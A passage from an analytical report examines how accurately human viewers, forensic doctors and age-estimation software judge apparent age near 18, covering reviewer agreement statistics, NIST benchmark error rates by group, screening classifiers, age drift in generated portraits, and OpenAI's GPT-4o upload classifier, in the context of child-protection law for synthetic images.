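share who see someone of 18 or over = 1 − Φ((18 − 17) / 2.04) ≈ 0.31 for the experts,

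and 0.33 for the lay people. The experts' advantage shrinks to two percentage points. But for a child of 12, the same calculation gives the experts an error rate of about one in 600. An average miss of under two years can therefore be perfectly adequate for recognising young children and still leave a great deal of error just below 18. On this evidence, the judges in *Land* were right to doubt that a paediatrician would see much that a jury could not.

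Measuring faces instead of judging them by eye has not solved the problem. Ferguson and Wilkinson describe a pilot study in which Cattaneo and colleagues used facial proportions to sort people into four age groups and got 60.3% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But everyone in the study was 6, 10, 14 or 18, and these four-year gaps made the task easier than it would be with a full range of ages.

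### Does experience with children help?

Ferguson and Wilkinson asked 504 people to judge age from 30 photographs, cropped to the face and hair, of white Europeans aged from birth to 16. The participants gave an age in years for 20 of the photographs and chose from four age bands, such as 6–10 or 11–15, for the other ten.

Viewers gave the exact age 16.5% of the time and came within a year of it 42.8% of the time. They chose the correct age band for 65.5% of the remaining pictures. Some guesses were 14 years too high and others 8 years too low. Ferguson and Wilkinson give an overall accuracy of 33% and call it poor, but this figure averages two different tasks, and naming the exact year is very hard. If guesses scattered around the true age with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, about 16% would be exact and 45% within a year, which is close to what they found. The results of Ratnayake and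 colleagues imply a spread only slightly narrower than that. The two teams reached opposite conclusions largely because they judged accuracy by different standards.

Familiarity with children made no difference. The 41 viewers who worked with children, most of them teachers, averaged 33%, against 35% for those who did not, and having children at home did not help either. These results give reason to doubt that a moderator who is a parent or a former teacher will be better at judging a child's age. Only one of the faces belonged in the oldest band, so the experiment provides little evidence about the boundary at 18.

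### How often reviewers agree

Kloess and colleagues also ran their own study, which measured agreement instead of accuracy. A researcher with more than eight years' experience in a national police unit and four police employees separately reviewed images from one completed criminal case. They marked each image they considered an indecent image of a child. Any two reviewers had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common.

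The ten possible pairs of reviewers agreed on 87% to 95% of the images. Most of the images were easy cases that neither reviewer marked, which inflates the figure. Among images that at least one of the two had marked, the pairs agreed on only 30% to 60%.

One pair shows how both figures can be true. These two reviewers agreed on 90% of all images and on 30% of those that either had marked. In 1,000 images, this corresponds to about 43 that both marked, 857 that neither marked and 100 that only one of them marked. Researchers often correct for agreement by luck with a statistic called kappa:

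κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each reviewer marked about 93 of the 1,000 images, they would agree on 0.093² + 0.907² ≈ 83% of them by chance. Kappa, which adjusts their observed agreement of 90% for chance, is then (0.90 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 0.41, the value Kloess and colleagues report for this pair. Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.73 across all ten pairs. They set 0.61 as the minimum for acceptable agreement, and three pairs in their table reached it, although they write that four did.

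These figures do not measure disagreement about age alone, because a reviewer who left an image unmarked may have judged that it showed an adult or that it was not indecent. None of the four police employees reviewed such images in their current jobs, so specialists might agree more often. Even so, a company that reports 95% agreement among its moderators should also report how often they agree on the images that at least one of them flagged.

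Most experiments require reviewers to give an answer, but in practice reviewers can decline. *Evaluation of Images Marked as Child Abuse by Digital Systems* (Liman, Kayhan and Yıldırım, 2025) examines opinions that forensic doctors in Karabük, Turkey, gave between 2015 and 2022. The doctors assessed 349 photographs and videos that automated systems had flagged as showing children. They judged 125 of the people shown to be adults, 82 very probably under 18 and 30 possibly under 18. They left the other 112, nearly a third, undecided.

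Nobody knew the true ages, so the results don't show whether the doctors or the software were right. If the doctors were right whenever they gave an opinion, and "possibly under 18" counts as a child, the software's precision was between 32% (if all the undecided cases were adults) and 64% (if they were all children). Leaving out the undecided cases gives 47%, which is misleading because it ignores this uncertainty.

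### Individual viewers and shared biases

With ordinary portraits, researchers can separate the habits of individual viewers from errors that most viewers share. In *Your ID, please?*, Davis and Attard‐Johnson (2022) asked 68 people to estimate the ages of 22 women aged 18 to 21. The women took the portraits at home, with and without makeup and with and without a face mask. Each viewer saw one of the four versions of each face for two seconds. The set also included six older women so that viewers would not notice that the others were all about the same age.

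Viewers overestimated the young women's ages by about two years when their faces were bare and by about four when they wore both makeup and a mask. Makeup and masks each raised the estimates, but their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects.

The differences between viewers were much larger. Averaged over all 22 women, one viewer guessed 2.3 years too low and another 15 years too high. Only eight of the 68 viewers came within a year of the truth on average, while 53 guessed more than a year too high. Most of this variation must come from viewers' lasting habits of guessing high or low, because random error would largely average out. Even if a viewer's individual guesses scattered by 4.2 years, the spread that Foitos and colleagues' networks predicted, the average of 22 guesses would scatter by only 4.2 / √22 ≈ 0.9 years. A shop assistant who guesses 15 years too high would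 see a 17-year-old as 32 and would not ask for proof of age, even under a rule to challenge anyone who looks under 25.

With children, the shared bias was in the opposite direction, toward underestimation. For *The Dartmouth Database of Children's Faces*, Dalrymple, Gomez and Duchaine (2013) photographed 80 white children aged 6 to 16 in identical black hats and gowns. They recruited 163 raters, mostly students, and at least 20 of them judged each child. The children's average age was 9.84 years, but the average estimate was 9.23. For individual children, the average estimate ranged from 3.3 years too low to 3.2 years too high, and was off by 1.36 years on average. A single rater's error would usually have been larger, because averaging across raters removed much of the random error.

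The individual results show that the bias varied with age. On average, the estimates were about 0.2 years too low for the 11 children aged 6 or 7, and 1.7 years too low for the seven aged 14 to 16. Raters put one 15-year-old girl at 11.7. Seven children are too few to prove much, and the procedure may also have contributed to the difference. The raters first saw sample faces aged 5, 10 and 15, which could have drawn their estimates towards the middle of that range.

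Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years is therefore not a sound way to correct for bias. The next table shows how much the direction of the bias matters. It uses the spreads calculated from the results of Ratnayake and colleagues and shifts the lay estimates up by two years, the bias found for the bare faces of the young women, or down by 1.7 years, the bias found for the older Dartmouth children.

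| True age | Experts, no bias | Lay viewers, no bias | Lay viewers, 2 years too high | Lay viewers, 1.7 years too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3% | 4% | 19% | 1% |
| 16 | 16% | 19% | 50% | 5% |
| 17 | 31% | 33% | 67% | 12% |

Each figure is the share of viewers who would judge the person to be 18 or over. The figures depend far more on whether viewers overestimate or underestimate a 17-year-old's age than on whether the viewers are doctors. Neither experiment shows which bias applies at 17, because the young women were all at least 18 and the children were at most 16.

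Studies disagree on whether viewers' own age affects their estimates. Davis and Attard‐Johnson found that older viewers overestimated the women's ages more than younger viewers did when the women wore makeup, masks or both, but the link was weaker and not statistically reliable for bare faces. Ferguson and Wilkinson found no effect of viewer age among viewers aged 17 to 82. The Dartmouth raters were under 20 on average, so their results may not reliably predict how a typical jury would judge the same children's ages.

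Bias between ethnic groups is harder to assess because most researchers removed the variation needed to measure it. Ferguson and Wilkinson note some evidence that people judge ages better within their own ethnic group, but say that few researchers have tested this. Their own experiment used only white European faces. Dalrymple and colleagues left out the few children who were not white, and all but three of the women in the makeup experiment were white, as were 65 of its 68 viewers. These experiments don't show how moderators on a platform with a worldwide audience would judge faces from other groups.

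### What averaging removes

Asking several people is an obvious remedy for individual error, but it only works on errors that differ from one viewer to the next. If viewers share a bias of b years, their individual guesses scatter around it with a standard deviation of s, and n of them judge a face independently, then

typical error of the average = √(b² + s² / n).

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not change. *Chronic and immediate refined carbohydrate consumption and facial attractiveness* (Visine, Durand and colleagues, 2024) was mainly about diet but provides suitable data. In Montpellier, 77 raters estimated the ages of 104 adults between 20 and 30, with about 16 estimates for each face. The average estimates were still 2.4 years too high. With b set to 2.4 and an assumed spread of 3 years, the formula gives a typical error of 3.8 years for a single viewer,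 2.5 for a panel of 16 and 2.4 for a panel of a thousand, so almost all the benefit comes from the first dozen or so viewers.

High agreement among raters does not guarantee accurate estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 for the consistency of the average estimates. With 20 raters per face, these correspond to roughly 0.41 to 0.83 for a single rater. The estimates still missed the children's true ages by more than a year on average, because the raters tended to make the same mistakes about the same faces.

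A panel helps offset the bias of a viewer like the one who guessed 15 years too high, provided its members have different biases. Giving the same moderator more pictures does not correct that moderator's bias. A company can measure the bias with photographs of people whose ages it knows, and the 22 faces in the makeup experiment were enough to reveal the largest biases.

### When there is no true age

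Apart from the two studies of reviewers, all of these experiments compare viewers' guesses with true ages, and none of them used pictures of synthetic people. If viewers on average take a real 17-year-old for 19, they are wrong by two years. A generated figure has no true age, so if viewers on average take it for 19, that is its apparent age. Any bias that all viewers share is then part of the apparent age, and the average guess of a large enough panel is correct by definition.

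Rosenbloom's experiment shows how this can completely reverse a score. Suppose a generator made ten figures who looked exactly like the women in the pictures, and the same 16 doctors judged them. The 69% would then estimate the share of viewers who see a minor, rather than an error rate. If a figure counts as a child when most viewers see one, then on every picture where most doctors answered "under 18", those doctors would be right, and the ones who answered "adult" would have misclassified a child as an adult.

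The results on disagreement carry over better to generated faces, because viewers with different habits will presumably disagree about those too. Expertise would have to be redefined as the ability to predict how old other viewers will think a synthetic person looks. A doctor who noticed something that nobody else did would be worse at this. Researchers could measure this ability by scoring each viewer's answers against everyone else's.

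### Can viewers tell that a face is generated?

Some legal tests, including the American rule on "indistinguishable" images and the British rule on pseudo-photographs, also require an image to look real. Experiments on detecting generated faces are relevant to both rules, but their results vary widely. In the reanalysis described earlier, people recognised about 85% of generated portraits. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which accuracy was no better than chance, and training people to look for flaws helped very little. It also describes work by Miller and colleagues in which viewers judged white generated faces to be human more often than they did photographs of real people.

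Viewers in a detection experiment know that some faces are generated and look for signs of it. Someone who came across the same portrait without warning would probably be more likely to take it for a photograph, so an 85% detection rate does not necessarily mean that most generated portraits fail the American test. The British wording is easier to satisfy, because a viewer can correctly identify an image as generated and still agree that it looks like a photograph. Detection rates therefore probably understate how many images the British rule covers.

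A court also cannot use an average over many pictures to determine how real one of them looks. Suppose viewers are shown 100 generated portraits and recognise half of them as generated. Each portrait might fool half of the viewers, or 50 portraits might fool everyone and the other 50 nobody. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but in the second there is little doubt about which images look real.

Real sets seem to lie in between. For the EEG study, 169 people each rated 40 portraits from older versions of Stable Diffusion on a scale from 0 for "definitely human" to 100 for "definitely AI". The ratings show that some generated faces are much easier to recognise than others. However, the researchers kept only portraits that reliably scored above 60, so the selected portraits can't be used to measure detection in general.

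Miller and colleagues also found that white generated faces passed as human more easily than other generated faces, and Nightingale and Farid found a similar difference in accuracy. The EEG paper attributes this difference to imbalanced training data. If it persists in current generators, a law that applies only to realistic images will cover images of some ethnic groups more readily than others, even when the same software made them.

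In the work by Miller and colleagues, the viewers who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. A moderation team that gave extra weight to its most confident members could therefore make worse decisions, and a court has reason to be wary of a witness who is certain that a face is real. However, the finding compares different people, so it does not show whether a viewer's confident answers are more often right than the same viewer's hesitant ones. It also concerns whether a face is real, so it may not hold for judgements of age.

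## Tests of age-estimating software on photographs and generated faces

Platforms can't show every picture to a panel of viewers, so they commonly use software to find the ones that show children. Most of this software estimates age from the face, according to *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually test it on photographs of real people, whose ages they know. A good result on photographs is useful evidence about generated faces, but it doesn't show whether the software and human viewers would estimate the same age for a generated face.

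### How a face becomes a number

An age estimator starts by finding a face in the picture, then crops and straightens it. It ignores everything outside the crop. Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025), in *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors*, describe one such system in detail. A large neural network, which other researchers had already trained on images and text, turns the crop into a list of 512 numbers. A much smaller network, the only part that Gaul and colleagues trained themselves, turns the list into 102 probabilities, one for each age from 0 to 101. The estimated age is the average of these ages, weighted by their probabilities:

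estimated age = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 101 × p(101).

Suppose the software gives a face a 30% chance of being 16, a 40% chance of being 18 and a 30% chance of being 23. Its estimate is 0.3 × 16 + 0.4 × 18 + 0.3 × 23 = 18.9. For another face, it might put nearly all the probability on 19. A site that classifies anyone with an estimate of 18 or more as an adult would treat the two faces alike, although the software gives the first a 30% chance of being under 18.

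Developers can also train the network to estimate directly whether someone is under a legal age limit. Gaul and colleagues added four outputs that score a face from 0 to 1 for being under 12, 15, 18 or 21. These scores may not be reliable as probabilities because they depend on the mix of ages in the training photographs, which in this case showed far more adults than children. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, early versions of the under-18 output were strongly biased towards classifying minors as adults.

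### What a small average error hides

The usual measure of an age estimator's accuracy is mean absolute error, the average difference between estimated and true age in either direction. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's regularly updated test report, consider it the wrong measure for age checks because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high.

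Age estimators, like human viewers, can have a small average error and still make many mistakes just below the legal limit. If an estimator misses by 2.5 years on average and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, it will judge about 44% of 17-year-olds to be 18 or over, but fewer than 1% of 10-year-olds.

NIST also reports FPR(x, y), the share of x-year-olds whose estimated age is at least y. For example, FPR(17, 25) is the share of 17-year-olds whose estimated age is 25 or more. If the legal limit is 18, they would wrongly pass as adults even under a rule that requires proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. FNR(x, y) measures the opposite error, the share of x-year-olds whose estimated age is below y.

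NIST runs the software on about eleven million photographs from four US government collections, taken for visas, after arrests, at border crossings and in immigration offices. On the visa photographs, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later. But average error is a poor guide to FPR(17, 25), the share of 17-year-olds the software judges to be 25 or older. In the August 2025 edition of the report, three algorithms had the same average error of 2.5 years on immigration-office portraits of people aged 18 to 24, but their FPR(17, 25) was 2.7%, 5.5% and 6.4%. A fourth algorithm had a larger average error, 3.0 years, but its FPR(17, 25) was 4.7%, lower than that of two of the other three.

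All four rates are also well above the 0.8% that the bell curve predicts for this cut-off, partly because large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts and partly because software can overestimate the ages of whole groups of people. The weighting probably contributes too, because NIST's rates by age give equal weight to twelve groups, while the average error depends on who was in the collection.

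In the February 2026 update, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average error of any entry for South Asian women, at 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. By 15 May, another company, Dermalog, had the lowest false positive rate in the test with a cut-off of 25, at 1.7% with a margin of error of one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This rate is directly comparable with the 6.4% above only if the ages, groups and photographs are the same. The rankings also depend on the weight given to each age, the groups tested, the resolution of the images and the cut-off, according to Singal's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026).

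### One algorithm by age and group

NIST publishes a report card for each algorithm. The algorithm with the 6.4% rate is cvut-002, which the Czech Technical University in Prague submitted in November 2024. The next table shows how often it overestimated people's ages, broken down by their actual age, based on the immigration-office portraits in the report by Hanaoka and colleagues.

| True age | Estimated at 25 or over | Estimated at 28 or over |
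|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 17 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| 18 | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| 19 | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 19.7% | 5.0% |

The error rate at 17 is about five times the rate at 14, so a test set with many 14-year-olds would make the software look more accurate than it is. Raising the cut-off from 25 to 28 removes most of the errors at every age, but it also raises the share of adults whose estimates fall below the cut-off from 14% to 23%, if every age from 18 to 71 is weighted equally.

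These rates average over men and women from six regions of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity. For 17-year-olds and a cut-off of 25, the groups differ enormously:

| Region of birth | Girls of 17 | Boys of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 17% (± 4) | 5% (± 2) |
| East Asia | 2.4% (± 0.7) | 0.6% (± 0.3) |
| Eastern Europe | 3% (± 2) | 0.8% (± 0.8) |

Among boys from the other three regions, the rate was 1% for South East Asia, 4% for South Asia and 11% for West Africa. The six rates for boys average just under 4%, so the overall rate of 6.4% implies a rate of about 9% for girls. Even allowing for the full margins of error, the software was more than ten times as likely to judge an East African girl to be 25 as it was to make the same mistake with an East Asian boy.

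The mix of people an image generator depicts may be very different from the mix photographed at an immigration office. The same software could therefore have a much higher or lower overall error rate on generated images without being any better or worse at judging a particular face. Image quality also affects accuracy. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of cvut-002 rose from 2.5 years on the immigration office portraits to 3.6 years on webcam pictures from the border.

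### Screening varied photographs

Gaul and colleagues wanted software for police who search large image collections, where faces are rarely as well lit and neatly framed as in an official portrait. They combined several public collections into a training set of about 300,000 photographs and tested their system on 39,000 others. They also assembled a harder test set of about 20,000 images with unusual poses, strong expressions or poor image quality.

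Their starting point was a plain age estimator. They added the four yes-or-no outputs, removed photographs with clearly wrong ages, left out one unreliable collection and made the network see each age group equally often during training. To compare the versions fairly, they set each one's cut-off so that it missed only 1% of the minors in the main test, which is a recall of 99%. They then calculated the F2 score, which combines precision and recall:

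F2 = 5 / (1 / precision + 4 / recall).

The plain estimator had a precision of 45.4% and a recall of 99%, so its score was 5 / (1 / 0.454 + 4 / 0.99) ≈ 0.801. The 4 gives recall four times the weight of precision, because Gaul and colleagues consider a missed child much worse than a false alarm that an officer can dismiss.

| Measure | Plain estimator | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, main test | 4.175 years | 4.068 years |
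| Precision at 99% recall, main test | 45% | 56% |
| F2, main test | 0.801 | 0.857 |
| F2, harder test | 0.742 | 0.833 |

The average error fell by only 0.107 years, or less than six weeks, but the number of adults flagged by mistake for every 1,000 minors in the main test fell from about 1,190 to about 780. The two measures can change by such different amounts because the average error covers everyone from infants to pensioners.

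In the main test, the F2 score rose from 0.801 to 0.857 entirely because precision improved, since recall was the same for both versions. Of the people the final version flagged, 44% were adults, so its score of 0.857 should not be read as a success rate of 86%. The score would be lower in a collection with fewer minors, because precision depends on the base rate.

Gaul and colleagues had to raise the plain estimator's cut-off from 18 to 32 to reach a 1% false-adult rate. In NIST's office portraits, a cut-off of 28 brought cvut-002's rate down to 1.1%, even among 17-year-olds. Harder photographs explain some of the difference, but wrong labels may explain some too, because about a quarter of the main test came from a collection with unreliable ages. If only one in 200 people labelled as a minor was really an adult, correct estimates for those people could make up half of the 1% false-adult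 rate, and the cut-off would have to rise to compensate.

Adding a single under-18 output and cleaning the training data raised precision from 45% to 58%. The final version was slightly less precise but did better on the harder test. NIST, however, found that developers who submitted a separate yes-or-no classifier did no better with it than by applying a cut-off to an estimated age. The results probably differ because the plain estimator in Gaul and colleagues' experiment was trained on images of relatively few children and had more room for improvement than a commercial product already tuned for age checks.

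For the final version, the designers left people between about 15 and 21 out of the training for the under-18 output, because borderline cases seemed to interfere with it. This improved results on the harder test, but it also meant that the output was never trained directly on anyone close to 18. Its score for a generated figure who could be 17 or 19 is therefore an extrapolation from clearer cases on either side.

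The 1% false-adult rate did not hold for every group. Recall rounded to 100% for faces that an automatic classifier labelled white, but it was 94% for those labelled Asian and for those labelled Black. At 94% recall, the software misses six minors in a hundred instead of one, though Gaul and colleagues describe recall as staying high. They warn that many of the Asian and Black faces came from collections with poorer images, so the test can't separate the effects of ethnicity and image quality.

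### When there is no clear face

Unlike these tests, which all start with a face, a benchmark by Kireev and colleagues uses 10,000 captioned images from ordinary web pages. Some show only part of a body, and some show drawings or sculptures. The team selected the images with software that can detect people even in cartoons or statues, and two of the researchers then decided whether each one showed a child.

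The labelling rules suit synthetic people unusually well because they are based on apparent age. The researchers marked an image "child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18, and did not look up anyone's real age. They found children in 1,675 images and no children in 8,262. They could not agree about the remaining 63 and left them out of the tests.

Kireev and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.98, which appears to measure agreement after the two researchers had discussed their differences. The kappa formula gives almost exactly 0.98 if the only disagreements are the 63 unresolved images. The figure doesn't show how often two people agree when they judge separately, as moderators often do, so it is weaker evidence than they suggest that the labels depend little on personal opinion.

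The image test used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that returns an age range for each face it finds. An image counted as showing a child if the lower end of any range was below 18. An image in which the service found no face counted as showing no child. In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged from the captions alone whether a child was present.

| Method | Child images caught | Other images flagged by mistake |
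|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Faces, using the middle of the age range | 61.0% | 2.5% |
| Faces, using the lower end of the range | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Captions or faces (lower end) | 75.3% | 8.2% |

Even the best method, which flagged an image if either the caption or a face suggested a child, missed about 414 of the 1,675 images. Its precision was about 65%.

The two rows for faces help explain why. Using the lower end of the age range instead of the middle is more cautious, but it doubled the false alarms and caught only three percentage points more of the child images. A stricter age rule can correct an estimate that is a little too high, but it has no effect when there is no estimate. Kireev and colleagues found that the missed images included children whose faces were hidden or only partly visible, where the service either detected no face or misjudged the age.

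Captions helped because they don't depend on a visible face. Together, the two methods caught 75% of the child images, less than the 1 − (1 − 0.641) × (1 − 0.459) ≈ 81% expected if their failures had been independent. Many captions also left out the people in the picture. One described a whale on a beach, so the model could not detect from it that a child was standing there. Other misses were plain errors, including one on a caption about high school students.

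DeepSeek-V3 never saw the pictures, so its result shows how much a caption reveals, not how well a language model judges age from an image. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can process the whole scene without a separate face detector, so it could estimate the age of a figure seen from behind. That removes one source of missing estimates, but a fluent answer may still be wrong. Such a model needs the same tests as an age estimator, including how often it mistakes 17-year-olds for adults and how closely its answers match those of human viewers when the figure is synthetic.

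### Asking for one age and measuring another

For generated portraits, researchers can compare the estimated age with the age they requested. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) sent 12,960 requests for realistic selfies to each of three image generators. The requests covered 212 nationalities and 30 ages between 10 and 78, split equally between men and women. Two age estimators, MiVOLO and a commercial model called JAM, then estimated ages from the images. The table gives the average difference between requested and estimated age, in years.

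| Generator | MiVOLO | JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.89 | 3.58 |
| Flux | 5.26 | 4.68 |

The correlation between requested and estimated age was at least 0.96 in every case, but almost any method that can tell a child from a pensioner will produce a high correlation over a range from 10 to 78. The correlation with JAM's estimates was much weaker within a single decade of requested age. For Flux portraits, it was 0.38 at requested ages 20 to 29 and 0.20 at 30 to 39.

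Results for teenagers depended heavily on the generator. For requested ages from 10 to 19, JAM's estimates differed from the requested age by an average of 1.92 years with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.80 years with Flux. Yet estimated and requested ages correlated more strongly for Flux (0.83) than for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.64). The Flux figures seem to have been in roughly the right order but at the wrong ages. The direction of such a large shift matters, because a figure requested as 14 could look 19 or 9.

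Large mismatches were less common. With Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.5, JAM put 2–3% of figures more than 11 years below the requested age and 3–5% more than 11 years above it. Novikov and colleagues conclude that generated portraits are too unreliable for high-stakes work that depends on exact ages, unless people filter them carefully first. That is sound advice for anyone training an age estimator on such portraits, but the mismatches could come from errors in JAM's estimates rather than from the portraits.

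### The generator or the estimator?

Novikov and colleagues treat the requested age as the truth. The difference they measure is the sum of two errors:

estimated age − requested age = (apparent age − requested age) + (estimated age − apparent age).

The first term on the right is the generator's error and the second is the estimator's. The experiment measures only their sum. For example, JAM's estimates for male Flux figures were on average 2.18 years above the requested age. This average would be the same whether Flux drew the men 2.18 years too old and JAM judged them correctly, Flux drew them as requested and JAM overestimated their ages by 2.18 years, or Flux drew them five years too old and JAM underestimated their ages by 2.82 years.

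The two estimators gave different results for the same pictures, so at least one of them must have made mistakes. Neither was consistently closer to the requested age. MiVOLO came closer on the Epic Realism portraits and JAM on the other two sets. The differences between generators are harder to interpret. Flux may be worse at following a requested age, but its portraits may also have some quality that makes both estimators less accurate.

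A close match between estimated and requested age does not show that an estimator can handle unusual faces. Gaul and colleagues also tested a version of MiVOLO, and its average error was 4.56 years on their main set of real photographs. On the Epic Realism portraits, it came within 2.99 years of the requested age. This may be partly because the generated portraits were clear and faced the camera. Real people also differ in how old they look for their age, while a generator asked for a 40-year-old may draw a typical one. An estimator that has learned what a typical 40-year-old looks like will then do well.

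A generator and an estimator could also agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose both learned from photographs in which many 17-year-olds were labeled as 20. When someone asked for a 20-year-old, the generator would draw a 17-year-old, and the estimator would return 20. The measured difference between the requested and estimated ages would be zero, even though most viewers might see a minor.

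The audit of eight generators by Wei and colleagues has the same problem, because they also counted the requested age group as correct when they tested the FairFace classifier on generated faces. They report that FairFace put 86% of faces in the right age group on a set of photographs without children or adolescents and did worse on two sets that included them, so the classifier is weaker at the ages where a mistake has the most serious legal consequences.

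Wei and colleagues find it reassuring that most errors fell in neighbouring groups and tended to cancel out overall. That is reassuring for their purpose, which was to measure how often generators produce people of different ages, but not for a decision about one portrait. The groups 10–19 and 20–39 are neighbours, so an error between them can classify a child as an adult. The boundary at 20 also doesn't match a legal limit of 18, because it puts an 18-year-old in the same group as a 12-year-old.

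Researchers could separate the image generator's error from the age-estimating software's error by asking a panel of viewers to estimate each face's age. The gap between the panel's average and the requested age would give the generator's error, and the gap between the panel's average and the software's estimate would give the software's error. The panel would not need to be large. Wei and colleagues recruited 19 people to check how well viewers could tell racial categories apart, and averaging about that many age estimates removes most of the random error.

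Such a study might also show that the best estimator on photographs is not the best one for synthetic people. A synthetic person's apparent age includes the bias that viewers share, so under an impression test the software should reproduce that bias. NIST scores software against dates of birth, so software scores better there if it corrects the bias. A developer can train an estimator to reproduce it by using viewers' estimates as the target instead of birth dates, as Foitos and colleagues did, but a high rank in NIST's evaluation doesn't show that an estimator was trained this way.

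### Drawings and other stylised figures

The laws of several countries, including the UK, Canada and Australia, can apply to figures that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Age estimators are least useful for these. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, the software generally found no face in cartoon-style images. The researchers discarded all images without a detectable face and generated new ones until they had 1,000 usable faces for each generator and type of request. This is reasonable in a study of photorealistic portraits, but the results don't cover the discarded figures.

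Even when software detects a drawn face, it may estimate the age poorly. Kireev and colleagues describe work by Szasz and colleagues, who collected 980 faces from children's book illustrations and labelled them as infants, children, teenagers, adults or seniors. Age estimators trained on human faces performed worse on these drawings. This is to be expected, because the shape of a drawn face depends on the artist's style as well as the character's age.

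There is also little material for testing age-estimating software. Kireev and colleagues found five public image collections for detecting children, of which three contain only photographs and two contain only AI-generated images. Every image in these collections shows a face. The group's own benchmark includes drawings and statues, and the two researchers who labelled it settled nearly all of their disagreements about apparent age, so people can often judge whether a stylised figure looks like a child. When the software gives no estimate for such a figure, it is mostly because the software was built for human faces, and a better tool could give estimates for more of them.

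A published error rate needs to account for images for which the software returns no age estimate. NIST reports these separately as failures to process. Kireev and colleagues counted them as "no child", which lowered the software's recall but reflected what would happen on a platform that acts only on a low age estimate. Excluding them can raise the reported recall considerably. Suppose a site has 1,000 pictures of children, a fifth of them drawings for which the software returns nothing, and the software correctly flags 95% of the rest. Its developer could truthfully report 95% recall on the images it processed, although the software caught only 760 of the 1,000.

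## Developers' own evaluations of ambiguous cases

Companies that run image generators constantly have to judge figures whose age or identity is unclear, and their published rules rarely explain how. OpenAI forbids outside developers from using its services to sexualise anyone under 18. Runway, which makes video generators, describes a similar ban in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Users who break it permanently lose their accounts.

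Neither wording is enough for a synthetic person, who is never literally under 18. The company also needs a rule for deciding cases by how old the person looks. Limiting its generator to adults would not avoid the problem, because the company would then have to tell adults from children in every picture of a person, not only in sexual ones.

### Classing borderline faces as children

The fullest published account of such a rule is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for an image generator it added to ChatGPT that March. It describes a classifier that labelled each picture users uploaded as containing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. If a picture showed both an adult and a child, the classifier was supposed to return "child". OpenAI based it on an under-18 classifier already used for Sora, its video generator,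 and tuned it to label borderline or ambiguous cases "child". The company warned that it would mislabel some younger-looking adults.

At launch, ChatGPT users could not edit photorealistic pictures of children, but they could generate new ones that complied with the other safety rules. If the classifier mistook a 24-year-old for a child, that person could not use ChatGPT to change the background of their holiday photograph. This is a small loss, so it made sense to accept that many adults would be classified as children in order to avoid classifying a few children as adults.

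OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images of children and adults, some photorealistic and some not.

| Correct category | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The classifier missed 3% of the children and 22% of the adults, as expected from its tuning. OpenAI did not publish a full count of which images received which wrong label, but most of it can be worked out from the table. The classifier correctly labelled about 0.97 × 1,113 ≈ 1,080 children. Its precision for the "child" label was 80%, so it must have used that label about 1,080 / 0.80 = 1,350 times, about 270 of them wrongly. It also mislabelled about 206 adults. Only about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic people were labelled "no photorealistic person", so nearly all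 of the 206 mislabelled adults, about one in five of all the adults tested, must have been labelled "child". The other 70 or so false "child" labels went to pictures that were not photorealistic.

The precision of 80% for adults looks alarming, because it seems to mean that a fifth of the people labelled "adult" were children. But the classifier missed only about 33 children altogether, and it used the "adult" label about 890 times. At most 4% of those labels can have gone to children, and the remaining errors were again pictures that were not photorealistic. The two labels have the same precision, yet an "adult" label was much better evidence that a photorealistic person was an adult than a "child" label was that the person was a child. (More than half of the photorealistic people in the test were children, so "child" labels would be less reliable still among ordinary uploads.)

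The card doesn't break down the 97% recall by age, which makes it harder to tell how well the classifier handles ambiguous cases. When age estimators mistake a child for an adult, the child is usually just under 18. If a tenth of the children in the test were 16 or 17 and the classifier never missed a younger child, its overall recall would be 97% even if it caught only 70% of the 16- and 17-year-olds (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97%). If half of the children were 16 or 17, it would have to catch 94% of them to reach the same overall recall. The card also doesn't explain how OpenAI decided who was a child, which matters most for people whose age is unclear.

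This test covered only uploads. For generated images, OpenAI relied on a separate classifier to block sexual content involving minors, and on another from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to find possible new CSAM. The card has no error rates for either. Its figures on age therefore cover only uploaded pictures, which may well show real people, and don't measure how well the company judged the apparent age of the synthetic people its generator drew.

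### What extra refusals cost

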